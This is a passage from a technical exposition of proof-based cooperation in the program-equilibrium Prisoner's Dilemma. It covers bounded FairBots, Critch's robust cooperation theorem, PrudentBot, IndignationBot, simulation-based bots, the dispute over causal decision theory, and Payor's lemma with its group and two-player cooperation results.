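If k is too small, both copies defect, as most people predict they would for every k. When G = 0 and k is less than the length of the sentence p(k), no proof of p(k) fits within the budget, because a proof contains the sentence it proves. At a somewhat larger k, the sentence fits but its proof may not. The theorem leaves open what happens just below k̂. Each k has its own sentence p(k), so the copies might cooperate at one budget and defect at a slightly larger one before they reach the point where they cooperate at every larger budget.

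### Fair agents

A copy has the same code and the same budget, which is a lot to ask of an opponent. Critch's more general result covers any two agents that respond to proofs of cooperation in the right way. He calls an agent A_k *G-fair* if

⊢ ∀k ∀Opp (□_(k + G(ℓ)) [Opp cooperates with A_k] → A_k cooperates with Opp),

where ℓ is again the length of the opponent's code. In words, PA can verify that a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation is sufficient for A_k to cooperate.

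G-fairness requires an agent to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect. FairBot_k is G-fair, but so is CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so being G-fair doesn't protect an agent from defectors. PrudentBot is not G-fair because it requires more than a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CliqueBot is not G-fair either, because it doesn't search for proofs at all.

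The budget has to grow with the opponent's code because the sentence "Opp cooperates with A_k" has to identify the opponent, and normally the only way to do that is to include its code. An agent with a fixed budget of 1,000,000 characters cannot write down the claim it has to prove about a program with 2,000,000 characters of code, though most of that code may be an irrelevant comment. A very large budget also makes a program longer, because the code of an agent B_n includes the number n, which takes about lg n binary digits. The term G(ℓ) gives the searching agent a larger budget for each character it has to read.

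### The robust cooperation theorem

Let A_m and B_n be two G-fair agents with different code, where m and n are separately chosen numbers. The *robust cooperation theorem* is that there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. The following conditions are enough for the proof:

- The proof expansion function E is such that k grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c.
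- f is a computable function that grows faster than E(c lg k) for every c, but slower than k.
- G(ℓ) grows faster than every multiple of ℓ.

The function f appears only in the proof, as the length limit in the bounded Löb theorem, and the agents don't use it. The condition on E ensures that a suitable f exists. If E is linear or polynomial, we can take f(k) = ⌊√k⌋ and G(ℓ) = ℓ², and PA can prove that they grow as required. An exponential E would not work, because if E(n) = 2ⁿ, then E(c lg k) = kᶜ, and f can't exceed that while staying below k.

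Write a for "A_m cooperates with B_n", b for "B_n cooperates with A_m", and |A_m| and |B_n| for the lengths of the two programs. Fairness of the two agents gives

- ⊢ ∀m, n (□_(m + G(|B_n|)) b → a)
- ⊢ ∀m, n (□_(n + G(|A_m|)) a → b)

The bounded Löb theorem applies to a formula with one variable, but "a and b" has two. Critch solves this with an "eventual cooperation" predicate. Let p(k) now be the statement that a and b hold for all m > k and all n > k. In the derivation, f is short for f(k), and c is a constant that depends on the two programs.

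1. ⊢ ∀k (□_f p(k) → ∀m > k □_(f + c lg m) (∀n > k (a ∧ b))), by quantifier distribution, which substitutes a particular m.
2. ⊢ ∀k (□_f p(k) → ∀m, n > k □_(f + c lg m + c lg n) (a ∧ b)), by quantifier distribution again, which substitutes a particular n.
3. ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_f p(k) → ∀m, n > k (□_(m + G(|B_n|)) b ∧ □_(n + G(|A_m|)) a)) for some k₁, because the proofs in line 2 eventually fit into both budgets.
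4. ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_f p(k) → ∀m, n > k (a ∧ b)), by fairness of both agents.
5. ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_f p(k) → p(k)), by the definition of p(k).
6. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k), by the parametric bounded Löb theorem.

The growth conditions matter in line 3. A_m has to find a proof of b within m + G(|B_n|) characters. Since m is greater than k and f(k) grows more slowly than k, the term m covers f(k) + c lg m. B_n's code has at least lg n characters, so G(|B_n|) covers c lg n. The same reasoning applies to B_n with the roles exchanged. Critch's estimate is more cautious because it allows each use of quantifier distribution to double the length of the proof. The total then contains 4f(k) instead of f(k), but 4f(k) is still small compared with m.

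Line 4 uses the agents' fairness. The earlier lines assume that eventual cooperation has a short proof, and derive that cooperation in each match has one too. Fair agents cooperate when such a proof exists, so every match ends in cooperation, which is the statement p(k).

Line 5 holds only for k above k₁, but the bounded theorem requires the implication for all k, so we set f(k) = 0 for k up to k₁. No proof has 0 characters, so the implication is trivially true for those k. Line 6 then gives the theorem, where r can be any number above k̂.

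Two agents with very different budgets can therefore cooperate. Let m = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000,000,000, and suppose for illustration that c = 1,000. For k just below m, with f(k) = √k, the proof in line 2 needs about 1,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 = 51,000 characters, far less than A_m's budget. A_m can predict an agent that searches proofs a thousand times longer than its own because the prediction only has to include the number n, not retrace B_n's search. If n were 2^10,000,000, the term c lg n would be ten billion characters, ten thousand times m, but with G(ℓ) = ℓ², A_m would have at least 10¹⁴ extra characters.

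The threshold r depends on the pair of agents because the proof of line 5 includes a verification in PA that both are fair, which takes longer for complicated programs. A designer therefore cannot be certain that any one budget is large enough for every fair opponent someone may write later.

The known bounds on E don't help much with estimating r either. Duclaux and colleagues proved their polynomial bound with degree 16. If E(n) is n¹⁶ and f(k) is √k, then f(k) overtakes E(lg k) for good only at k = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This threshold comes from the proof and the bound used, and actual agents may start cooperating at much smaller k. Their machine-checked table of matches gives both players the same k, so it confirms that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy but doesn't cover different budgets m and n.

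### Unexploitability at every budget

It is much easier to show that FairBot_k can't be exploited, provided the proof system proves nothing false about what the opponent does in this match. As in the unbounded case, FairBot_k cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. This argument doesn't depend on E or Löb's theorem, and it holds for any proof budget k.

If the opponent halts, the consistency of PA is enough to ensure that FairBot_k doesn't cooperate while the opponent defects. Suppose the opponent defects against FairBot_k. PA can prove this by retracing the computation. If FairBot_k also found a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.

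A false axiom in FairBot's proof system is less dangerous when opponents have to halt. In the unbounded theory, a FairBot whose proof system included the false axiom that PA is inconsistent could be exploited by an opponent that searched PA for a contradiction without limit. If the opponent instead stops after checking all proofs of at most n characters, it finds no contradiction and defects. FairBot_k's proof system can prove this defection by retracing the finite search. The system is still consistent if PA is, so it does not also prove cooperation, and FairBot_k defects.

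The results that Duclaux and colleagues checked in Lean show which outcomes hold at every budget and which need a large one. In the table, CupodBot_k defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Here G = 0.

| Opponent | FairBot_k plays | Opponent plays | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | every k |
| CupodBot_k | D | C | every k |
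| CooperateBot | C | C | every k above some threshold |
| FairBot_k | C | C | every k above some threshold |

Even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, FairBot_k cooperates only when k is above some threshold. A single proof shows, for all k at once, that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k. Substituting a particular k adds about lg k characters, so the resulting proof fits into the budget once k is large enough. Below the threshold, FairBot_k finds no proof within its budget, so it defects and receives 3.

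How FairBot_k fares against CupodBot_k was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. Exchanging C and D everywhere in FairBot_k, including in the sentence it searches for, gives CupodBot_k. Their system treats the symbols for the two actions alike, so the same exchange turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in both programs therefore exchanges the actions they play. When FairBot_k meets CupodBot_k, this exchange turns each program into the other, so they must play opposite actions, either (C,D) or (D,C). FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so the outcome is (D,C).

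All of this assumes that FairBot_k reads the code its opponent actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a variant that receives only a probability distribution over possible opponents. It cooperates if the programs it can prove to be cooperative have a total probability above some threshold. This variant can be exploited even if its proof system is sound, because the actual opponent may be a program it cannot prove to be cooperative.

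### Whether an opponent gains by switching programs

If k is above the threshold, two copies of FairBot_k are a program equilibrium for the same reason as two unbounded FairBots. Each player gets 2 and could get more only by exploiting the other, which FairBot_k prevents. If both budgets are above r, a player gains nothing by having the larger one, and even the agent with the smaller budget cannot be exploited.

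A pair of FairBots may not be an equilibrium when k is below the threshold for mutual cooperation. Suppose k is large enough for FairBot_k to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, but too small for two copies of FairBot_k to cooperate. Each player then gets 1 from a pair of FairBots. If one player switches to CooperateBot, FairBot_k finds a proof and cooperates, so both players get 2. The original pair is therefore not an equilibrium. If k is so small that FairBot_k can't prove that any opponent cooperates, it behaves like DefectBot, and neither player can gain by switching.

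A player facing FairBot_k loses nothing by submitting CooperateBot when k is large, but if many players did so, defection would become worthwhile. Duclaux and colleagues studied this by simulating populations of eight programs, matched at random, in which programs that scored above average became more common. The payoff was 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Every randomly drawn population ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot_k survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a program named TitForTatBot.

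This is stable only if some FairBots remain. In a population of only FairBot_k and CooperateBot, a DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot_k, so its average exceeds the 2 that the others earn only if more than two thirds of the population are CooperateBots. Two of the outcomes in the simulation also depend on an unsolved question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption about that question, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The exact figures would change with a different selection of programs.

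### The dispute over causal decision theory

Critch points out that two FairBots with large enough budgets do better than the classical equilibrium of mutual defection, although they play only once and have no reputation to protect. They also avoid the risk of exploitation that usually comes with cooperating in a one-shot game. One can use this result to object to *causal decision theory*, which recommends the act with the best expected effects. A player's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no effect on the other player's move, so the theory recommends defection. A program that reasons this way defects against FairBot_k, which therefore defects too, and each gets 1, while two FairBots get 2 each.

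A causal decision theorist can answer that the benefit comes from choosing the program, which is a different act from choosing a move. The opponent reads the program before acting, so the choice of program affects what the opponent does. A causal decision theorist who expects to face FairBot_k therefore has good reason to submit FairBot_k too. Critch and colleagues describe program equilibria as equilibria between the agents' designers. On this view, FairBot's success is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the designers' game and requires no new theory of rational choice.

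A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues supports the causal theorist's account of where the benefit comes from. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. Then equilibria in which players don't randomize produce only the outcomes of such equilibria in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. If a program cooperated in such an equilibrium, its owner could substitute a lookalike that defects. The opponent would act as before, so the owner would gain. Cooperation can therefore survive only if changing a program's behavior can change what the opponent sees.

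But this theorem changes one player's program while holding the other's fixed, and critics of causal decision theory object to that assumption in some cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the wider dispute in a discussion of functional decision theory, a rival of the causal theory. Proponents of functional decision theory think we should judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. Their theory recommends cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's twin, whether or not the twin can inspect anything. They would say that if two players are certain to reason identically, it makes no sense to ask what happens when only one of them changes.

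The two sides also judge FairBot's own move differently. Once FairBot_k has found its proof, the opponent is certain to cooperate, and defecting would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. A causal theorist holds the opponent's action fixed and concludes that cooperating at this point earns 1 less than defecting, even if it was wise to submit a program that does so. A defender of FairBot replies that a program that defected after finding the proof would have different code, and the opponent would have read that code instead. Whether the move is rational then depends on whether we hold fixed the opponent's action or the way the opponent responds to code.

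The causal theorist and the critic can both recommend FairBot_k to a designer who chooses the program before anyone reads it. They disagree about an agent that had no say in its code and whose code others have already read. If that agent reasons causally, it defects against FairBot_k and gets a payoff of 1. The causal theorist says the agent was unlucky in the program it was given, since no move available to it would have caused FairBot_k to cooperate. The critic blames the agent's causal reasoning for the lost payoff.

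## What finite proof search costs and where it breaks

The theorems about FairBot_k concern which proofs exist within its search limit. A real machine also has to find one. Some agents have to prove that another agent's search fails, which is much harder than proving what happens when it succeeds.

### Proof length and search time

FairBot_k checks texts in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, texts of 100 characters. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Each further character multiplies the work by 50. A formal proof of 100 characters would be very short. Even for a proof that DefectBot defects, Critch and colleagues give only an upper bound of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages.

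Oesterheld argued in 2019 that programs that run each other are more efficient than programs that search for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both FairBots check the right proof first, each cooperates within a fraction of a second.

This only helps if someone has already found the proof. The opponent could find it and send it to FairBot_k. Suppose FairBot_k checks the text it receives first and runs the full search only if that text is not a valid proof. The text then affects how long the program runs but not what it returns, so the earlier theorems still apply and an invalid proof gains the opponent nothing. A defector, however, has no valid proof to send, so FairBot_k must still check every text before defecting, unless its designer lets it give up early.

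Stopping a proof search early can change how an agent behaves. *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion, describes bots built on any prover that always halts and never confirms a false claim about what a program returns. These two properties make such a FairBot unexploitable, but they don't guarantee that it cooperates with a copy of itself. The Löbian argument assumes that the program cooperates if any proof exists within the budget, and a guided prover may miss some proofs. For the argument to work with such a prover, PA would have to prove from the prover's code that the prover finds the proof in question. One reply recommends a prover that looks for mentions of itself in the claim it is trying to prove.

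Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots with guided search could run, halt and cooperate on an ordinary home computer, and asked how much their code could differ. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Duclaux and four co-authors, comes close to an answer. It implements nine programs in Lean, with handwritten, machine-checked proofs of what they play against each other. An automated pipeline that turns descriptions in ordinary language into Lean theorems independently re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes. So software can find such proofs, but here it found them outside the match, and two FairBots that each find their own proof during play would be a further step.

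Programs in real tournaments have used cruder methods. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, a February 2026 interview with Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan describes a tournament for short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran too long. Many of them searched the opponent's code for a string that promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which the winning program contained such a string but defected.

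### Proving that a search fails

If FairBot_k finds no proof of x, then x has no proof of at most k characters, though x may still be true. Duclaux and colleagues point out that PA can always prove that a bounded search failed, but the shortest such proof may be much longer than k characters.

PA cannot prove that an unbounded search for a PA proof fails, because that would prove PA's own consistency. This is why PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If it used PA for this check too, it would defect against FairBot and even against a copy of itself.

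With bounded searches, PA can prove such failures without the consistency axiom, but the proofs are long. A PA proof that FairBot_n's search fails against DefectBot also shows, with minor changes, that PA has no contradiction of about n characters. By Pudlák's lower bound, such a proof needs at least about n/(log n)² characters, which is more than a million for n = 10⁹ if we ignore constants. In PA+1, a single proof covers all n, and substituting 10⁹ adds only about 30 binary digits. So without the axiom, PrudentBot could cooperate with FairBot_n only if its own search limit were nearly as large as n or larger.

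Critch and colleagues listed whether a bounded PrudentBot exists as an open problem, though they thought current methods might be enough to solve it. Oesterheld remarks that the details of the search matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot. If we keep the consistency axiom, the bounded Löb theorem seems to be enough to show that two copies cooperate. Let PrudentBot_k search up to k characters in PA for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and up to k characters in PA+1 for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Let p(k) be the sentence "PrudentBot_k cooperates with its copy".

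1. PA+1 ⊢ ∀k (PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot), because a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent.
2. ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (PA+1 has a proof of at most k characters that PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot), by substituting k into the proof of line 1.
3. ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_k p(k) → p(k)), from line 2 and the source code.
4. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k), by the parametric bounded Löb theorem.

A similar argument works against FairBot_k. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot_k defects at every budget, because a sound system never proves that CooperateBot defects.

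### Hobson's bot with two searches

PrudentBot's decision depends partly on what its opponent would do against DefectBot, in a match that isn't taking place. In *Yet More Modal Combat*, Donald Hobson objects that a real opponent might notice something odd about this imagined match and respond to that instead of playing the game. He proposes a bot that considers only the actual match, using a weak proof system W and a strong one S, both sound.

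1. It defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
2. If W doesn't, it cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
3. Otherwise it defects.

A weak system is enough to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so Hobson's bot defects against CooperateBot. Hobson's bot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only when S has proved that the opponent cooperates.

Two copies of the bot cooperate with each other if S can prove that W is consistent, for example when W is PA and S is PA+1. If W proved that one copy cooperates, the other copy would defect and exploit it, which is impossible because the bot is unexploitable. Both searches in W therefore fail. Once S can prove this, each copy behaves like a FairBot that uses S, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem.

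The design fails against FairBot. One commenter considers the case where W is PA and FairBot also uses PA. To prove that Hobson's bot cooperates, FairBot has to prove that the search in W fails, which would amount to PA proving its own consistency. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. Since S is sound, it doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates, and Hobson's bot defects too.

Another commenter generalizes this, saying that a FairBot that uses a system T can achieve mutual cooperation with Hobson's bot only if T proves that W is consistent. If proofs can have any length, no sound T is strong enough, though Hobson expected that some system would be. Suppose FairBot finds a proof in T that Hobson's bot cooperates. Finding it is a finite computation, and even very weak systems of arithmetic, including the weakest one Hobson suggests for W, can prove the result of a finite computation. W then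 proves that FairBot cooperates, so Hobson's bot defects, and T has proved something false. The bot can't distinguish a cooperating FairBot from CooperateBot, because W can prove that each cooperates. Barasz and colleagues had found a similar limit for programs that consider only what PA proves about the actual match.

Hobson also suggests using the same proof system for both searches, but with a much smaller length limit for one. This could avoid the problem, because a proof that retraces FairBot_k's successful search may be too long for the short search to find. FairBot_k would then have to prove that the short search fails, which Hobson does by going through every short text. If the limit is 100 characters, the proof must cover about 10¹⁷⁰ texts, so k has to be larger than that, and FairBot_k still has to find the proof. A shorter proof may exist, as it does for the sentences Con(n), but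 Hobson doesn't give one.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, because each only needs to prove what happens when the other's search succeeds. PrudentBot and Hobson's bot also require proofs that searches fail, so one agent's system has to be strong enough to show that another's can't prove certain statements. On AXRP, Filan notes that an agent with too strong a proof system can make it hard for others to prove anything about it.

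Small details of a proof system can also matter. Duclaux and colleagues settled the match between FairBot_k and CupodBot_k with an argument that exchanges C and D. Critch and colleagues had rejected that argument because the exchange does not extend to the proof checker. The argument works in the newer system because the axiom about the two actions doesn't specify which is 0 and which is 1. If an axiom said that C is 0 and D is 1, exchanging them could change the length of a proof, and the argument wouldn't apply as it stands.

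### Programs that Löb's theorem makes defect

CupodBot_k cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. Two copies with a large k defect against each other, although many readers told Critch and colleagues that they expected it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot_k does. As Oesterheld explains on AXRP, C and D are mere labels in the logic. Two copies that each search for a proof that the other plays one of these labels both end up playing it.

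Critch's IndignationBot defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and cooperates otherwise. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, Critch shows that it defects even against CooperateBot, which never defects. Let d be the sentence "IndignationBot defects against this opponent".

1. ⊢ □d → □(IndignationBot cooperates → the opponent defects), because an implication is true whenever its first part is false.
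2. ⊢ □(IndignationBot cooperates → the opponent defects) → d, from the source code.
3. ⊢ □d → d, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ d, by Löb's theorem.

The argument uses no fact about the opponent, so IndignationBot defects against everyone, like DefectBot. Critch accepts that the code fails to capture indignation, but finds it more interesting that a simple program can do the opposite of what it obviously seems to do. IndignationBot still defects against every opponent when the length of proofs is limited, as *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports. If d has a proof of at most k/2 characters, a few more lines prove the implication within k characters once k is large, so the bounded Löb theorem applies with f(k) = ⌊k/2⌋.

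The same program appears in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues under the name DIMCID. They prove that two copies defect against each other, but an exercise marked "easy" gives mutual cooperation as the outcome between DIMCID and CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since refuted the exercise's claim, which also contradicts Critch's earlier result. That earlier result also settles what happens between FairBot_k and IndignationBot_k, which the 2022 paper leaves open. For large k, IndignationBot_k defects, and FairBot_k therefore defects too.

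CIMCIC, another program from the 2022 paper, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays an exact copy of itself, the two halves of this sentence are the same, so a proof is easy to find. For large k, it also cooperates with FairBot_k. If the proof system proved that CIMCIC defects, it would also prove the implication, because the first half would be false, and CIMCIC would then cooperate. A sound system therefore never proves that CIMCIC defects. IndignationBot, by contrast, defects if the system proves that it defects.

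Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organizations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then become transparent to each other, they could end up like two CupodBots, each defecting because it can now predict that the other will. Critch and colleagues advise such organizations to adopt FairBot-like policies first. They sketch a joint document, the "cooperative affidavit", that predicts cooperation on the basis of mutual inspections. It contains no means of enforcement, and its prediction comes true because each side's policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will. The theorems don't show how closely an organization's policies can resemble a program's response to a proof, which is an empirical question.

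Several of the paper's ten open problems concern searches that fail. For CupodBot_k against CIMCIC_k, Critch and colleagues could rule out only the outcome in which CupodBot_k exploits its opponent. Another problem adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection, and asks for an agent that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can prove only mutual defection, and encroaches if it can prove neither. A proof of mutual defection then depends on the failure of the search for mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues also ask for a provability logic that tracks proof lengths, so that the program that works out matches between unbounded agents could calculate how large k must be. Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem settles several of the ten problems for their proof system.

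The theorems extend to programs that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95. Only the actions are uncertain, since each program still needs an ordinary proof about its opponent's probability of cooperating.

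### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two play each other with ε = 0.05, each call has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so a match takes about 20 calls on average. The last call returns C, and every earlier call copies it.

A constant defector exploits this program 5% of the time and earns 1.1 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the defector's earnings to 1.002 but raises the average number of calls to 1,000. On AXRP, Oesterheld agrees that the back-and-forth is wasteful when ε is small, and suggests that a compiler could recognize the pattern and choose the depth of the chain at random, without making the calls.

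Whether proofs or simulations are faster therefore depends on whether the programs are given a proof or must search for one. Critch and colleagues argue that checking a supplied proof may take less time than 20 calls. An exhaustive search for even a 100-character proof, however, is infeasible.

Simulation has its own problem with more than two players. With three players, each call has to simulate two opponents, so if ε is below one half, new simulations start faster than old ones stop. In later work with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld solves this by giving all the simulations the same random numbers, so they all stop at the same point.

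The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and Oesterheld is not sure how bad this is. Defecting against CooperateBot could be risky, because an opponent's author might sometimes submit CooperateBot and otherwise submit a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. In a real tournament, though, Oesterheld thinks most programs that always cooperate are probably just mistakes, and that one should try to exploit them. A natural way to do this is to look first for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent still cooperates", and defect if there is one. But Oesterheld points out that, as with PrudentBot, other agents may be unable to prove that this first search fails.

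In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Let e be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and f the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot".

1. ⊢ □e → f, from FairBot's source code.
2. ⊢ f → e, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action.
3. ⊢ □e → e, from lines 1 and 2.
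4. ⊢ e, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of e and cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot. To let PA reason about chance, Oesterheld treats the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/32, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first five bits are all 0. Line 2 then needs only two cases, one where those bits are all 0 and one where they aren't.

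Oesterheld's proof does not limit the length of proofs, but the same steps work for FairBot_k. Lines 1 to 3 hold for all k at once with □_k in place of □, and the bounded Löb theorem gives line 4 for large k. The match has no long chain of calls, because FairBot_k never runs its opponent. However, whenever the ε-grounded FairBot runs FairBot_k, it must wait for the whole proof search to finish.

CIMCIC cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot without Löb's theorem, because line 2 is what CIMCIC needs to prove. The original PrudentBot defects, because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes PrudentBot's condition to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 in the example above.

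In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld says he likes the proof-based approach but questions how many programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan treats the proofs as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld shares this more metaphorical reading, and accepts that the mathematical model then differs somewhat from how real agents would work.

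## Payor's lemma and cooperation without Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referring sentence and inner necessitation (⊢ □x → □□x). Either may be missing if □ means something other than proof in PA, such as confident belief. James Payor found a lemma that also leads to cooperation but whose proof needs neither. Critch published it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) and applied it to groups of agents.

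### The lemma and its proof

Payor's lemma is that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology, because an implication is true whenever its second part is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distributivity from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption of the lemma.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

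Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the proof could finish by citing that theorem. This is unnecessary because line 5 proves the antecedent of line 3, the lemma's own assumption. The proof never uses inner necessitation and has no counterpart to the sentence ψ in Löb's proof. The agents still refer to themselves through their source code.

Lines 1 to 4 also show that Payor's assumption is at least as strong as Löb's, so in PA the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't. It becomes useful when □ has another meaning. An extreme example is to read □x as "x is true", which makes □x equivalent to x. Necessitation, distributivity and even inner necessitation then hold trivially. Löb's theorem fails, because □x → x is now a tautology even when x is false. Payor's lemma still holds, because its assumption becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x. Löb's proof fails on this reading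 because it needs ψ to be equivalent to "if ψ, then x", and if x is false, ψ would then be equivalent to its own negation.

### Cooperation in a group

Critch states his result for three agents, here Alice, Bob and Carol. Let A, B and C be the sentences that each of them cooperates, and let U be "A and B and C". Each agent has a proof system that extends PA, written □_A, □_B and □_C. Let □_U x mean that all three systems prove x. The agents satisfy these conditions:

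1. ⊢ □_A(□_U U → U) → A
2. ⊢ □_B(□_U U → U) → B
3. ⊢ □_C(□_U U → U) → C

Let U be the statement that all three members cooperate, and let □_U mean "provable in all three systems". Each member cooperates if its own system proves □_U U → U, which means that if all three systems prove U, then U is true. Combining the three members' conditions gives ⊢ □_U(□_U U → U) → U. The operator □_U satisfies necessitation and distributivity because each of the three systems does. Payor's lemma, with U as x, therefore gives ⊢ U, so all three cooperate.

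In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if verifying that it cooperates would be enough for it to cooperate. Suppose the members cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. If the group verifiably cooperates, then it is verifiably trustworthy, so its members cooperate. The group is therefore trustworthy. This reasoning is a proof that the members can verify, so they cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the group result, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

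One commenter worried about the case where U has no proof. The implication □_U U → U is then trivially true, so Alice would cooperate if she could prove that U has no proof. Another commenter thought that agents would have little reason to adopt such a self-sacrificing policy. Payor replied that Alice can never prove that U is unprovable, because a consistent system cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable within that system.

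Critch describes the group's cooperation as unexploitable, but the lemma alone doesn't prove this. Like G-fairness, the three conditions allow CooperateBot, which can be exploited. So suppose that Alice cooperates *only* if she finds the proof in condition 1, and that all members use the same sound proof system. If Alice cooperates, then ⊢ □U → U. By Löb's theorem ⊢ U, and by soundness everyone cooperates. Showing that the group cooperates therefore doesn't require Löb's theorem, but this proof that a defector can't exploit Alice uses it. If □x just meant "x is true", □U → U would be a tautology and Alice would cooperate with anyone.

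Payor's reply also assumes that Alice's system is no stronger than the others. Suppose Alice uses PA+1, her rule assigns PA to Bob, and Bob always defects. PA proves that Bob defects, and hence that U is false. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and hence that PA doesn't prove U. Alice can then prove □_U U → U because she can prove that its antecedent is false, so she cooperates and Bob exploits her. The conditions still guarantee that three willing members with different systems cooperate, but don't always protect a member from an unwilling one.

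### Payor's FairBot and betrayal

Payor presented a version for two players in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). He first considered a player who follows CIMCIC's rule, cooperating when it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The opponent cooperates when it proves that the player cooperates. The player can't prove its implication unless it can also prove that, if it cooperates, there is a proof that it does. Payor therefore changed "if I cooperate" to "if I provably cooperate".

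Let F be "the player cooperates" and O "the opponent cooperates". The new rule is

F ↔ □(□F → O).

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) calls a program with this rule the Payorian FairBot. Payor's reason for the rule is that Alice shouldn't get stuck thinking endlessly about Bob thinking about Alice. Alice's own choice affects what Bob can find out about her, so she can assume she has made it and see how Bob would respond.

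*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes the rule in terms of betrayal, which occurs when the opponent defects even though there is a proof that the player cooperates. The player defects if and only if PA cannot rule out betrayal. If the opponent follows the same rule, then O ↔ □(□O → F).

1. ⊢ □F → □(□O → F), because F implies □O → F.
2. ⊢ □F → O, from line 1 and the opponent's rule.
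3. ⊢ □(□F → O), by necessitation from line 2.
4. ⊢ F, from line 3 and the player's rule.

Line 2 means a fair opponent never betrays anyone. If there is a proof that the player cooperates, the player can't betray the opponent, so the opponent has no reason to defect. Knowing this, the player cooperates. The same argument with the roles swapped gives ⊢ O. The two programs can have different code, and the proof again uses only necessitation and distributivity.

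A reader found it odd to treat betrayal as entirely the opponent's choice, because betrayal also requires a proof that the player cooperates, and whether such a proof exists depends on the player.

### Two worlds deep

The same result has a proof by *possible worlds*, a standard method in the logic of □. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and some worlds are visible from others. □x is true at a world if x is true at every world visible from it. Both players' rules hold at every world, because PA proves them from the source code.

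Suppose the player defects at a world w₀. By the player's rule, □(□F → O) is false there, so □F is true and O is false at some world w₁ visible from w₀. The opponent defects at w₁, so by the opponent's rule, □O is true and F is false at some world w₂ visible from w₁. But □F is true at w₁, so F is true at w₂, which is a contradiction. Therefore the player cooperates.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* interprets w₁ as the player's picture of its opponent, assuming that the player's cooperation is provable. In w₂, the imagined opponent imagines the player, and the reasoning ends there.

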